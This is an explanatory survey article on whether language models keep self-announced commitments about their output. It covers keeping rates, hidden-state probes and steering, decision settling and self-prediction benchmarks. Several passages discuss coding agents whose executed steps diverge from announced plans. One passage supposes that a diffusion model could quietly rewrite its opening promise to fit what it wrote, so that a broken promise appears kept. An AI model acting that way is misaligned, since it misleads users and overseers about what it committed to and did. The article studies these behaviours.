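# Whether language models can make and keep commitments about what they will write

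## What a commitment about upcoming text is

A commitment about upcoming text is a statement by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that text it has not yet written or an action it has not yet taken will have a given property. For example, a model may open a reply with "I will answer in exactly three numbered points, in 120 words, without the word 'however', and end with 'That is all'." Models also often say that an answer will be short, that they will read a file before editing it, or that they have picked a secret word for a guessing game. Sometimes what follows has the stated property and sometimes it does not, largely because of how these programs produce text.

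The sentence, called the three-point promise from here on, combines four kinds of commitment: a number of parts (three points); a length (120 words); an avoidance constraint, which requires that something never appear (no "however"); and a terminal constraint, which the text must meet at its end ("That is all"). *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) sorts the requirements in users' prompts similarly, into length, format, number of items, and content to include or exclude. It classifies a required closing phrase as content to include.

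These kinds of commitment fail differently. A single "however" breaks the avoidance constraint, and nothing written later can repair it, while nobody can tell whether the closing phrase is in place until the reply stops. The commitments also limit one another, since three points in 120 words leave 39 words a point after the three words of "That is all". Anyone scoring the reply first has to settle some ambiguities in the sentence that makes the commitments. It contains the word "however" itself, so a program that searches the whole reply would report a breach before the first point. It also doesn't specify whether its own 21 words count towards the 120, or whether 118 words would be close enough.

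### How a model produces text

A model writes one token at a time, each a word or part of a word. Shkolnikov (2026) describes this process as a causal chain in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The tokens so far determine the model's hidden state, a large set of numbers that the user never sees. The hidden state determines a score for every possible next token. A selection rule picks one token, which joins the earlier ones, and the cycle repeats. The reply ends when the rule picks a special end token.

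Selection usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. The probability of choosing a token with score x is proportional to exp(x/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one is chosen 73% of the time at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and 62% at T = 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the top score. Because of this chance, the same prompt can produce one reply that keeps the three-point promise and another that breaks it, so a single reply is weak evidence of how reliably a model keeps its promises. Researchers cannot always remove the chance. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's interface to its GPT-6.1 Sol model fixes the temperature at the default.

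Many models also write reasoning text, which they produce for their own use before answering. They generate it the same way as the reply, but they can use it to write a draft, count the words and write a second draft. Once a token is in the reply, the model can't change it.

Once a model has written a promise, the promise becomes part of the input to every later step. It can affect what follows only as other text does, by shifting the scores of later tokens. The standard design keeps no record of open promises, and nothing stops the model from using a word it promised to avoid unless someone adds software such as constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break a formal rule.

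A model's earlier words affect the odds of what it writes next. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) tested this on 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It put questions such as "Is chess a sport?" to each model, set the answer to Yes in one copy of the conversation and to No in the other, then asked a different question about the same subject. The two copies differed by one token, and that token changed the odds of a Yes to the second question. Sometimes an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely. Training models to follow instructions produced this opposite effect on more questions, and in one model, changing the system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the conversation) reversed how the model used its earlier answer. So there is good reason to expect that a written promise will influence what comes after it, but less reason to assume that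 it will always make the model more likely to keep the promise.

The pull also seems to depend on the model's generation. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models moral dilemmas along with a position the model had not preferred, and varied only whose position the prompt said it was. GPT-4o, from 2024, adopted the planted position in 91% of trials when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer and in 17% when it was attributed to another AI. The gap was five points for the newer GPT-5.4. In both experiments the experimenter planted the answers, and neither experiment involved a promise about upcoming text.

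A promise also influences later steps only while it remains in the input, and many products trim or summarise old turns to save computation. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing a model's past replies with one-sentence summaries often doesn't reduce quality. It can even improve quality, because models rely too heavily on their earlier replies and carry old errors forward. But if a summary omits a promise to write "without the word 'however'", that promise can no longer influence the text that follows.

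### Self-prediction, plan, commitment and obeyed instruction

Four different things can stand behind a reply of 120 words.

A commitment about upcoming text can be a self-prediction, which is a model's forecast of a property of its own output. For example, an experimenter asks how long the model's answer to some question would be, and the model writes "about 120 words". The experimenter then asks the question itself in a fresh conversation that does not include the forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the model has made an error but has not broken a promise. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) formalizes self-prediction by treating the model as a policy π, a rule that assigns probabilities to next tokens given the text s so far. A model can predict a property f of its output if it can compute f(π, s) directly, without first writing the output. For properties of the near future,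 the target is the average value of the property over the next K tokens, taken across all the continuations the policy might produce. One of the paper's tasks asks a model for the K-th word of its coming reply, with K between 1 and 10 and no reasoning text.

A plan is anything in the model's hidden state or reasoning text that already shapes the coming text, whether or not the user is told about it. A model can plan to make three points without committing to them, and it can also commit to a choice it has not made. Shkolnikov gives an example of the latter, in which a user tells a model to pick a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". If many copies play this game at temperature 0 up to that point, they all reach the same state. When they are then asked for the number at a higher temperature, they may give different answers. Since the copies were in the same state before the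 question, none of them can have already held a number of its own.

A plan that a model announces to the user is a commitment. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) collected such plans from 5,851 recorded sessions of coding agents, which are models that read and edit files and run programs. They sorted announced and executed steps into six types of action, such as reading, writing and executing, and defined divergence as 1 − LCS(P, L)/|P|. |P| is the number of steps in the plan P, and LCS(P, L) is the largest number of planned steps that appear in the same order in the action log L, with gaps allowed. An agent that announces "read, write, execute" and then reads, executes and writes has two of three steps in order, so its divergence is one third.

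Tang and colleagues use a narrower criterion, counting only promises to act after the current reply. They exclude narration such as "let me check that" and statements of ability such as "I can set reminders". Their underlying definition, in which a debtor owes a creditor an action within some window of time, still fits the three-point promise. The model is the debtor, the user is the creditor, and the window closes when the reply ends.

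The last of the four is an obeyed instruction, as when a user asks for 120 words and the model delivers them without comment. This requirement is an imposed constraint because the user or an experimenter set it, whereas the three-point promise creates self-announced constraints, which the model stated first. Mixed cases are common, such as when a user asks for brevity and the model replies "Sure, in three points". Several researchers use "commitment" for an internal event, the moment when a model's choice stops changing. We call that event settling instead.

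### The keeping rate and the effect of stating a promise

The obvious measure is the keeping rate, the share of outputs that have the promised property among those where the promise was in place. On its own, this rate can mislead, because some outputs would have had the property anyway. Subtracting the share of outputs that have the property when no promise is stated gives the effect of stating the promise. This difference helps distinguish promises that change the text from those that only describe what the model would have written without them.

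The figures below are invented. They compare 100 replies that begin with the three-point promise to 100 replies to the same question that begin with no announcement. A reply of 108 to 132 words counts as 120 words.

| Property | Promise stated | Nothing stated | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbered points | 95% | 40% | +55 |
| About 120 words | 30% | 12% | +18 |
| No "however" | 97% | 96% | +1 |
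| Ends "That is all" | 88% | 0% | +88 |
| All four together | 24% | 0% | +24 |

The promise about "however" has the highest keeping rate in the table but almost no effect. With 100 replies in each group, a one-point gap is well within chance. The length promise is broken seven times in ten but still affects the text. The bottom row is the product of the four keeping rates, which assumes that the failures are unrelated. By that estimate, the whole promise is broken three times in four, although three of its four parts look reliable.

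The subtraction can mislead if the model decides for itself when to promise, because the replies with a promise may be the ones that would have had three points anyway. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could measure divergence only in the 2,646 sessions where their method found a stated plan, and they note that the missing sessions are not a random sample. In a better design, the model writes its promise, the experimenter deletes it, and the model continues from the same place.

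Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with answers instead of promises in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, about the latitudes of cities. They then asked for a final answer with the first one either visible or hidden, and sometimes added advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

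Many other studies lack a usable comparison. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), every model voiced strong commitment to its rules in every run, and later compliance was 93.8% for one model and 97.1% for another. These rates measure how often the models kept their commitments, but not how much stating them contributed, because there were no runs without a strong statement to compare against. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does include a comparison. Its agents played repeated games and switched actions 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. But each agent also read the other's messages, so its own announcement accounts for an unknown part of the drop.

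The measured effect of telling a model to commit can depend on the baseline. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) told a question-answering agent partway through its work to commit to a reasoning strategy, and measured how much the number of steps varied over ten runs of each question. The number of steps varied 28% less than when the agent was given a neutral filler text of the same length. It varied 15% less than when nothing was added, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The number of steps varied somewhat more with the filler than with nothing added, though this difference was not statistically significant.

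The property being scored matters as much as the baseline. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) had eight models answer contested questions under various imposed word limits. With no limit, the models averaged between 181 and 441 words. Under a 1,000-word cap, all eight averages were still below 1,000, so a score for "under 1,000 words" would probably show perfect compliance and no effect. Yet every model wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with the cap as without it. This is in slight tension with *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026), which reports that asking for a word count near a model's natural length, or setting a loose ceiling above it, often changes nothing. A cap at several times the natural length may work as a hint that the user wants a long answer, though neither experiment tests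 that.

### What keeping a promise takes

Keeping the three-point promise involves several separable pieces of work, and a model can fail at any of them.

Something has to settle the promised property of the text. This can happen before the model puts anything into words. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) tracks a model's preference among a fixed set of answers and finds it stable some tokens before the answer appears, including in cases where the answer is wrong. The property can also be settled later, while the model writes out its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents typically settled on an action around the middle of their reasoning text, after changing preference six times on average. Or the announcement may itself settle the property. When a model promises three points, two or four may have been nearly as likely until it wrote "three",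 which then became part of its input. Stating the promise should have a large effect on the later text in that case, but a small one if the property was already settled.

Being able to describe the property is separate from having it. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey five artificial constraints, and the training made the model worse at reporting them. This result covers only one model and one domain. A model can also state a constraint that it isn't following. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested for this by copying the conversation after each of the early turns and asking the model, in the copy, to restate its constraints.

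While writing, the model has to keep applying the requirement, so that a commitment to avoid "however" still makes that word less likely a hundred words later. It also has to track its progress by estimating how many words it has written and which points it has finished. It has to stop in the right place, so if it committed to ending with "That is all", the token that ends the reply must come directly after those words. Finally, it can check the text, but this is useful only if it can still revise. A model that drafts in reasoning text can find that its draft is 140 words long and cut twenty to meet a 120-word limit, whereas a model that notices the overrun in the reply itself can acknowledge the mistake but can't remove the extra words.

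Most experiments on constraints cover only this later work, because the model never promises anything in them. The experimenter writes a requirement into the prompt and counts how often the output meets it. In a typical case, *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) takes prompts from IFEval, a benchmark of formatting instructions, and compares compliance with and without an extra task appended. Both conditions include the instruction, so the comparison measures how the added workload affects compliance but not how much the instruction itself contributes.

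Such results apply only partly to promises. To write 120 words, a model must hold the target, track its progress and stop at the right point, whoever set the target, and a model that misses a user's target will very likely miss its own. But tests with imposed constraints cannot show which promises a model makes unasked, or whether it would have done most of what it promised anyway. Research on broken promises can have the same limitation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies games in which each model's public announcement is assigned, and leaves self-written announcements to future work. It argues that a model which abandons an assigned announcement would probably abandon its own. That may be true, but a model may already lean towards an action it chooses to announce, so it could break self-written promises much less often than assigned ones.

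## What a model's internal state holds about text it has not yet written

The text of a reply doesn't show whether a model that announces "three points" had settled on three before writing the word, so researchers examine the model's hidden states. In most of their experiments, the model answers ordinary questions or works under an imposed constraint, and the researchers check how much its hidden states contained about the answer before the model wrote it. Almost none of the experiments involve a promise.

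### How probes and steering work

To build a probe for reply length, a researcher runs a model on thousands of prompts, saves the hidden state h at the last token of each prompt, and records the length T of the reply the model then writes. The simplest kind of probe is linear. It predicts T as w·h + b, which means it multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A fitting procedure chooses the weights and constant that give the smallest errors on these examples, without changing the model itself. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that weren't used in the fitting.

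If the probe does well on new prompts, the hidden state contains enough information to estimate the reply's length, but the model may not use that information. For example, requests for a proof tend to get longer replies than trivia questions. A model has to distinguish these requests to answer them, so a probe could use that distinction to predict length fairly well even if nothing in the model represents length. A plan, in the sense used so far, has to shape the coming text, so a successful probe isn't enough to show that a model has one.

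Steering experiments provide stronger evidence. The researcher adds a multiple of some direction, often the probe's own weights w, to the hidden state while the model writes, and checks whether the text changes as predicted. Any large enough push can disturb a model, so a careful experiment also tries random directions of the same size. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that an agent's hidden states could be used to predict how decided it was between four possible moves. But when the researchers pushed those states in a direction associated with a particular move, the agent switched to that move in only 3.6% of cases, exactly as often as with random pushes.

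### How much is left to write

Length is the property researchers have measured most precisely. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using seven sets of prompts. Two sets consist of instructions to count up or down between zero and a given number, which determines the length of the reply. The other five contain maths problems and knowledge questions that don't specify a length. The baseline the probes had to beat was the best single guess for each set, its median length.

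Before the model wrote anything, the probe's average error on the five natural-language sets was 0.57 to 0.88 times the baseline's. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Prompts | Average error of the median guess (tokens) | Average error of the probe (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 150 | 30 |
| Counting down | 150 | 5 |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 59 | 42 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 166 | 115 |
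| Multiple choice with reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 204 | 117 |
| Long reasoning problems (OpenThoughts) | 212 | 142 |
| Short factual questions (TriviaQA) | 58 | 44 |

These estimates are informative but rough. Llama's answers to the grade-school problems average about 227 tokens, so an error of 42 tokens is almost a fifth of a typical answer. The figures also exclude every reply that hit a cutoff of 1,024 tokens, including about a third of the OpenThoughts replies.

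Much of the remaining error comes from chance as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues had Llama answer each grade-school problem ten times and found that the length of one answer typically differed from the median of the other nine by 35 tokens. All ten answers start from the same hidden state, so no probe that reads only that state could do much better. The length of a freely written answer therefore isn't settled before the first word. Even a model with perfect access to its own state could promise a length only to within about 15%, unless making the promise narrowed the range.

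Some of the signal is also visible in the prompt. A simple statistical model given only the length and vocabulary of each grade-school problem achieved about half of the probe's improvement over the baseline. The other half must come from something less obvious in the hidden state, which could be a better understanding of the problem rather than a representation of the response's length.

A second probe read the hidden state at every token of the reply and estimated how many tokens were left. If the model's early estimate contained all the available information about where the reply would end, subtracting one from it for each token written would work just as well. The second probe was more accurate than this countdown by more than one token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and prompt set, so in most cases the hidden states gain new information about the ending as the model writes.

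When Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, wrote "Wait" in the middle of a maths solution, usually to take back a step, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average. At comparable positions without a "Wait", it fell by 0.7. The probe may simply have learned to add tokens whenever "Wait" appears, since the comparison positions contained other words, so the jump doesn't show that the model had detected more work to do. There were only 55 such events, all in replies where the probe's estimates were already poor. In one example, the estimate rose from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained.

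The steering result bears more directly on whether the model uses the estimate. Merzouk and colleagues took the probe's direction at layer 24 of Llama's 32 layers and added varying amounts of it while the model solved grade-school problems. Across the usable range, the average answer length rose steadily with the amount added, from 155 tokens to 283, compared with 227 without steering. At two earlier layers, larger amounts made the text degenerate or run to the cutoff. The researchers chose layer 24 after seeing the results for all three layers, and they did not try random directions or check whether the steered answers were still correct. They conclude that the direction can control length, but leave open whether the model uses it without steering.

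Models may also represent dictated lengths differently from natural lengths. Probes trained on the counting tasks beat the baseline on natural text in none of 22 attempts, while probes trained on natural text beat it on counting in 10 of 18. The counting sets are small and repetitive, so the probes trained on them may have learned something specific to strings of numbers. Still, to keep a promise of "120 words", a model has to combine a dictated length with content that has its own natural length, and neither kind of probe covers that combination.

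### Words and answers chosen in advance

The best evidence that a model plans content comes from rhyme. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, was given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" as the second. Patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already active in its hidden state at the line break, before it had begun the second line. A model that improvised would choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of that line.

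Changing these patterns at the line break changes the line the model writes, so they meet the stricter definition of a plan. Suppressing "rabbit" makes the model write a different line that leads up to "habit". Inserting the pattern for an unrelated word, such as "green", often produces a line built to end on that word. In a test on 25 poems with two such words, the line ended on the inserted word in 70% of cases. The pattern for "rabbit" also helps produce an earlier word in the line, the "like" that introduces the comparison.

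Such planning doesn't seem to happen every time. Patterns for planned words turned up in only about half of the poems examined, either because the method misses some or because the model sometimes improvises. The planning also extends only one line ahead. The user set the rhyme, but the model picked the word. It didn't announce its choice, but it could have promised to use that word if asked.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked for signs of planning over whole replies. They used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the base versions of the same models, which had no training as assistants. From the hidden state at the end of the prompt, their probes tried to predict six things about the reply:

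- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- which of four animals a story would introduce
- which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes beat random guessing on the last four, and their estimates of length and number of steps correlated with the actual values. These correlations were stronger in the chat models than in the base models. The probes also kept some accuracy on a second set of prompts of the same type, so they had learned more than the quirks of one dataset.

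Dong and colleagues call this "response planning", but their experiments don't include steering, and they say that the causal role of these representations is unknown. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because the prompt itself gives clues about the response. A story that opens at a farm makes some animals more likely than others, and a harder maths problem needs more steps. Merzouk and colleagues' check on prompt vocabulary suggests that such clues can account for a good part of a probe's success. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" for their own results, which seems the right choice for most of Dong and colleagues' results too.

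Their work does suggest how the information changes during the reply. They tested the probes for the story animal and for answer correctness at several points in the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle, and recovered towards the end. Dong and colleagues read this as the model forming a rough outline, then writing word by word with a local focus, then returning to the larger goal. Another possible explanation is that the probes were trained on states at the end of the prompt, and states in the middle of a sentence look different. If the drop is real, it would make promises about the end of a long reply harder to keep, since the information would be weakest when the model has to work towards the ending.

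Size seems to help somewhat. Within each of four model families, probes worked better on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters. The pattern did not hold across families, and in Merzouk and colleagues' one test of a 32-billion-parameter model, the estimate made before writing was no better relative to its baseline than Llama 3.1 8B's. All these models are far less capable than the best current ones, whose hidden states outside researchers cannot see.

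The models could not state all of this information. When Dong and colleagues asked them to estimate how long their responses would be, their written estimates were much less accurate than the probes' estimates.

### When a decision settles

A model can report a decision in a promise only if it has already made that decision. Two experiments used the model's own probabilities for a fixed set of answers, rather than a fitted probe, to measure when it decides.

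*When Does a Language Model Commit?* used yes-or-no questions about sums, such as whether four numbers add up to an even number. Qwen3-4B had to write a few lines of working and finish with a verdict. At every token before the verdict, the experimenters computed

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no),

where P(yes) is the probability that the model would state a "yes" verdict if it continued with one at that point, and P(no) is the same for "no". A δ of 2 means that "yes" has 88% of the probability shared between the two. They counted the answer as settled from the first token where the eventual answer had at least this much of a lead and never lost first place afterwards.

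On average, the answer settled 17 to 31 tokens before a reader could see it. For the even-or-odd question, it settled a little over halfway to the verdict, which appeared around token 43. When the question was which of two sums was larger, the answer settled after about five tokens, and this was the only task where the model made mistakes. Perhaps the model can guess which sum is larger without doing the addition but has to add to know whether a total is even, though the experiment doesn't test this. The replies were short and generated without random sampling. In a version with stricter formatting, the answer settled fewer tokens before it appeared.

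*The belief-action gap* examined longer decisions. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, choosing one of four moves at each step. It typically wrote about 1,500 tokens of reasoning per move. The experimenters interrupted this reasoning at up to 80 points per decision, forced an immediate choice, and recorded the probability of each move.

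With no reasoning, the move that the agent would eventually make had an average probability of 0.34, compared with 0.25 for blind guessing. By the last quarter of the reasoning, that probability had risen to 0.92. The agent's most probable move changed about six times before it settled. The chance of a change by the next checkpoint fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 1.9% in the last tenth, so the agent settled gradually rather than at a single moment.

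If this agent had announced a move at the start by drawing from its initial preferences, and the announcement had no effect on its reasoning, its announcement would have matched its final move about a third of the time. Even if it had said "I will go left", it could only have been making a forecast, because it had not yet decided. The same applies to a model that promises to make three points before anything in its hidden state favours three.

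Waiting for high confidence helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Once the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance that the favourite would change at least once more. This figure probably understates the risk, because it covers only moments when the agent was confident in the move it ended up making, and nobody can identify those moments at the time. The agent may also have been more than 90% confident in some other move, in which case a change was certain to follow. For an agent that knows only its current confidence, the chance of a later change is therefore at least 8.9%. In both experiments, an observer can tell only in hindsight that a choice has settled.

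A model has a much better basis for a promise it makes late in its reasoning. When the reasoning text clearly stated the chosen move, the preference had settled before that statement in all but about one case in a thousand, typically some 500 tokens earlier. Models that reason before they reply could benefit, since even the first line of the reply comes after the reasoning. But this helps only with what the reasoning worked out. A model may have decided on its answer but not on how many words it will use to explain it.

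Making a promise early can also cause the model to keep it. At various points in the agent's reasoning, the experimenters added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. When the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, this always changed the favourite to the move in the added sentence. At 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the favourite in only about 10% of cases overall. The agent did not write these sentences, and they called a move correct without promising to make it. Still, the result suggests that a written announcement has the most influence when the model is least decided. This would make early promises more reliable than the agent's initial preferences imply, although the agent might make a worse move to keep some of them.

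Written text changed this agent's decisions far more than edits to its hidden states did. When the experimenters gave it the opening of its reasoning from a different decision, the move from that decision had a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for its original move. Replacing the hidden states of the last twelve reasoning tokens redirected at most about a fifth of decisions. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* similarly reports that steering could shift δ but did not reliably change the answer the model went on to write. These negative results cover only the layers and edits tested, but they fit the idea that the text a model has already written does much to hold it to a course.

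### Whether success shows before the writing starts

If a model's hidden state showed in advance whether the model would follow an instruction, a model with access to this signal could avoid promising what it was about to get wrong. An outside program could also use the signal to warn of failures early, with a controlled rate of false alarms.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found that the internal state of small, now old models partly predicts whether they will follow an instruction. Before the model wrote anything, linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.88 on tasks not seen in training, but they were close to guessing on unfamiliar kinds of instruction. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random success above a random failure, and 0.5 is guessing. Steering along the probe's direction slightly improved compliance.

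A later paper, *How LLMs Follow Instructions* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026), concludes instead that models monitor their compliance as they write and do not plan it beforehand. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained probes on nine tasks, including writing a given number of words, avoiding a word, and keeping to a formal style. Just before the response, probe accuracy was near 0.5, or chance level. It rose sharply once the response began and stayed between 0.85 and 0.95.

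This result may be due more to the data than to the models. Rocchetti and Ferrara gave each task both correct and incorrect responses and drew part of this material from existing datasets, so the model they probed may not have written all the responses. A probe can't use a model's state before writing to predict whether somebody else's text will obey the instruction, so it would score near chance on those responses whether or not the model plans.

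A probe can be accurate during the response even if the model isn't monitoring its own compliance. If the task is to avoid the word "house" and the text so far is "I live in a tiny house", the hidden state will reflect that the word has appeared, and the probe can use this. Heo and colleagues' result is the better evidence about the state before writing.

Rocchetti and Ferrara's probe for all nine tasks together did worse than most of the single-task probes, and probes for one task often failed on another. Like the failure on unfamiliar instructions in Heo and colleagues' work, this suggests that models have no general internal signal that they are going to comply. To predict whether it could keep the three-point promise, a model might therefore need a separate signal for each of the promise's four parts.

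Steering can still improve compliance without any such general signal. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's hidden states on inputs with and without a given instruction. Adding the difference to the model's states made it follow constraints such as an output format more closely. This difference represents the presence of one particular instruction, not whether the model will obey it. The result shows that the model represents a requirement in a form that can be used to steer it, and that it doesn't always apply the requirement as strongly as it could.

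### Models that draft the whole text at once

All the models so far write from left to right. In DiffusionGemma, a text-diffusion model that Google DeepMind released in 2026, an estimate of the reply's length is visible almost immediately. The model instead starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas repeatedly, usually 12 to 16 times. Positions after the end of the reply receive a padding token. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of padding at each position to calculate the reply's expected length. If pᵢ is the probability that position i holds padding, the expected length is the sum of (1 − pᵢ) over all positions. For example, if the first 50 positions certainly hold words, the next 10 each have a 50% chance of padding and the rest certainly hold padding, the expected length is 55 tokens.

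In one experiment, a model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one round of revision, it was nearly certain that every position after 55 would be padding, though it was still unsure about many of the earlier words. The finished reply had 50 tokens. When the number of sentences requested was varied, the model's first estimate of the reply's length stayed close to the final length, and two rounds later it was almost exact.

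This evidence comes from one question with a required number of sentences, and it shows an early estimate of length that the model can still revise. The left-to-right models also had information about length before they wrote, but researchers needed a probe to find it. In DiffusionGemma, the estimate is part of the draft that goes into the next round, where it can directly affect how the model fills the space.

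DiffusionGemma can also change the beginning of a reply after drafting the rest. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give the answer before the reasoning. Its early draft began with 9, which is wrong. Over the next three rounds, it filled in the reasoning and corrected the opening to 8. In principle, it could do the same with a promise, drafting "in three points", writing four, and then changing the opening to "in four points". The user would see a kept promise, although the model had changed the promise to fit the text.

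Engels and colleagues tested this kind of revision only with answers, and it didn't always work. Sometimes an early wrong answer was never corrected, often when correcting it would have meant shifting every later token by one position. A reply longer than 256 tokens needs more than one canvas, and the model finishes each canvas before it starts the next. While writing the second canvas, it therefore can't revise a promise it made in the first, just as an ordinary model can't revise text it has already written.

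## How accurately models say what they are about to write

A model can use the information in its hidden state to make a good promise only if it can put that information into words. The models that Dong and colleagues studied were bad at doing this for length. Other researchers have asked models to forecast single words, final verdicts and the cost of whole tasks. All these forecasts were self-predictions that experimenters asked for, not promises that the models volunteered, and the experimenters normally kept the forecast out of the conversation in which the model then did the work.

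### The standard test and its first results

A test of self-prediction usually starts with a question that has many reasonable answers, such as which country should come next after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model answers "Honduras", the experimenter records a property of that answer, for example that its second letter is "o". In a fresh conversation, the experimenter quotes the same question and asks what the second letter of the model's answer would be. The model's accuracy is the share of its predictions that are correct over many such questions. The experimenter must compare this with the accuracy of always guessing the most common second letter.

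A model that accurately predicts its own answers may have no special information about itself, because an outsider who had read thousands of its answers might predict new ones equally well. Experimenters can test this by training a second model on questions and the first model's answers to them, then having both models predict the first model's answers to new questions. If the first model is still more accurate, it may be using information that the record of its behaviour doesn't contain.

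In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own answers, then compared their accuracy with that of other models trained on the same answers. Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. In another pairing, the figures were 49.4% and 36.6%. Although the training used only a model's most likely answer to each question, the distribution of its predictions roughly matched how often it gave each answer.

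Accuracy was much lower before the training, at 32.6%. Untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, so some of the gain may have come from learning to answer such questions at all. *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, an online discussion of the work, adds that untrained GPT-3.5 predicted itself less well than Llama 70B predicted it. Untrained GPT-4 predicted itself only a little better than other models predicted it. A chatbot that promises "three points" normally hasn't had this training, so the untrained results are probably the better guide to it, though all these models are now old.

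Even the trained models failed to predict features of their longer outputs, including how long a response would be, which character would appear in a story, and whether a review they wrote would be favourable. They also had no advantage over other models in predicting how they would react to the question "Are you sure?" These results cast doubt on the three-point promise, because it concerns the structure of a whole reply rather than one letter of a short answer.

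A slightly earlier test, the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), includes a task in which a model predicts its own output tokens. Binder and colleagues report a score of 0.26 on this task, which rose to 0.41 after their self-prediction training. In another task, the model is given a situation that two decision rules fit equally well and must say which rule it would follow. Reviewing this work in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) notes that several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, predicted their outputs somewhat well. On the decision rules, every model was only marginally above chance.

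### Forecasting a word and forecasting a verdict

Introspect-Bench, by Naphade and colleagues, tests models that have not been trained to predict their own output. Its word task uses 200 requests for creative writing and asks the model to name the k-th word of the reply it would write. The model answers at temperature 0 without reasoning first, and only an exact match counts, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Ten models scored between 38.2% (Hermes 4 405B) and 60.4% (Llama 3.3 70B).

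These scores are more impressive if k is large, but the paper is inconsistent about its values. The main text gives a range of 1 to 10, while the appendix, which has the exact prompts, lists only 1, 2 and 3. Forecasting the first word takes little foresight, because a model that would begin with "Once" only has to write "Once" in answer to a different question. The tenth word depends on nine others that the model hasn't written. The prompt also gives "The", probably one of the most common opening words, as a sample answer, and the results don't include a score for a program that always guesses the most common word at each position. A score of 55% could therefore reflect foresight over ten words, or little more than knowledge of how replies tend to begin.

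The benchmark also asks models to look further ahead, to the verdict that a chain of reasoning will reach. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas, each with two possible actions, and kept the 196 on which three judge models disagreed strongly. For each dilemma, they compared three sets of probabilities for the two actions:

- p, which the model gives after reasoning step by step, averaged over ten runs
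- p′, the model's forecast of that result, made without reasoning
- p*, which the model gives when it answers the dilemma at once

If p′ is closer to p than p* is, the model has apparently foreseen some of the difference that reasoning makes. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two actions A and B, it is

KL(p‖q) = p(A) log[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) log[p(B)/q(B)].

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero when p and q are the same, and it becomes large when q gives very little probability to something that p makes likely. If a model gives action A a probability of 0.8 after reasoning, a forecast of 0.6 has a divergence of 0.09, and an immediate answer that gives A a probability of 0.3 has a divergence of 0.53, using natural logarithms.

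For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the average divergence was much lower for the forecasts than for the immediate answers. The paper plots this result for several levels of reasoning effort but doesn't give the values. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its later verdict before it reasons.

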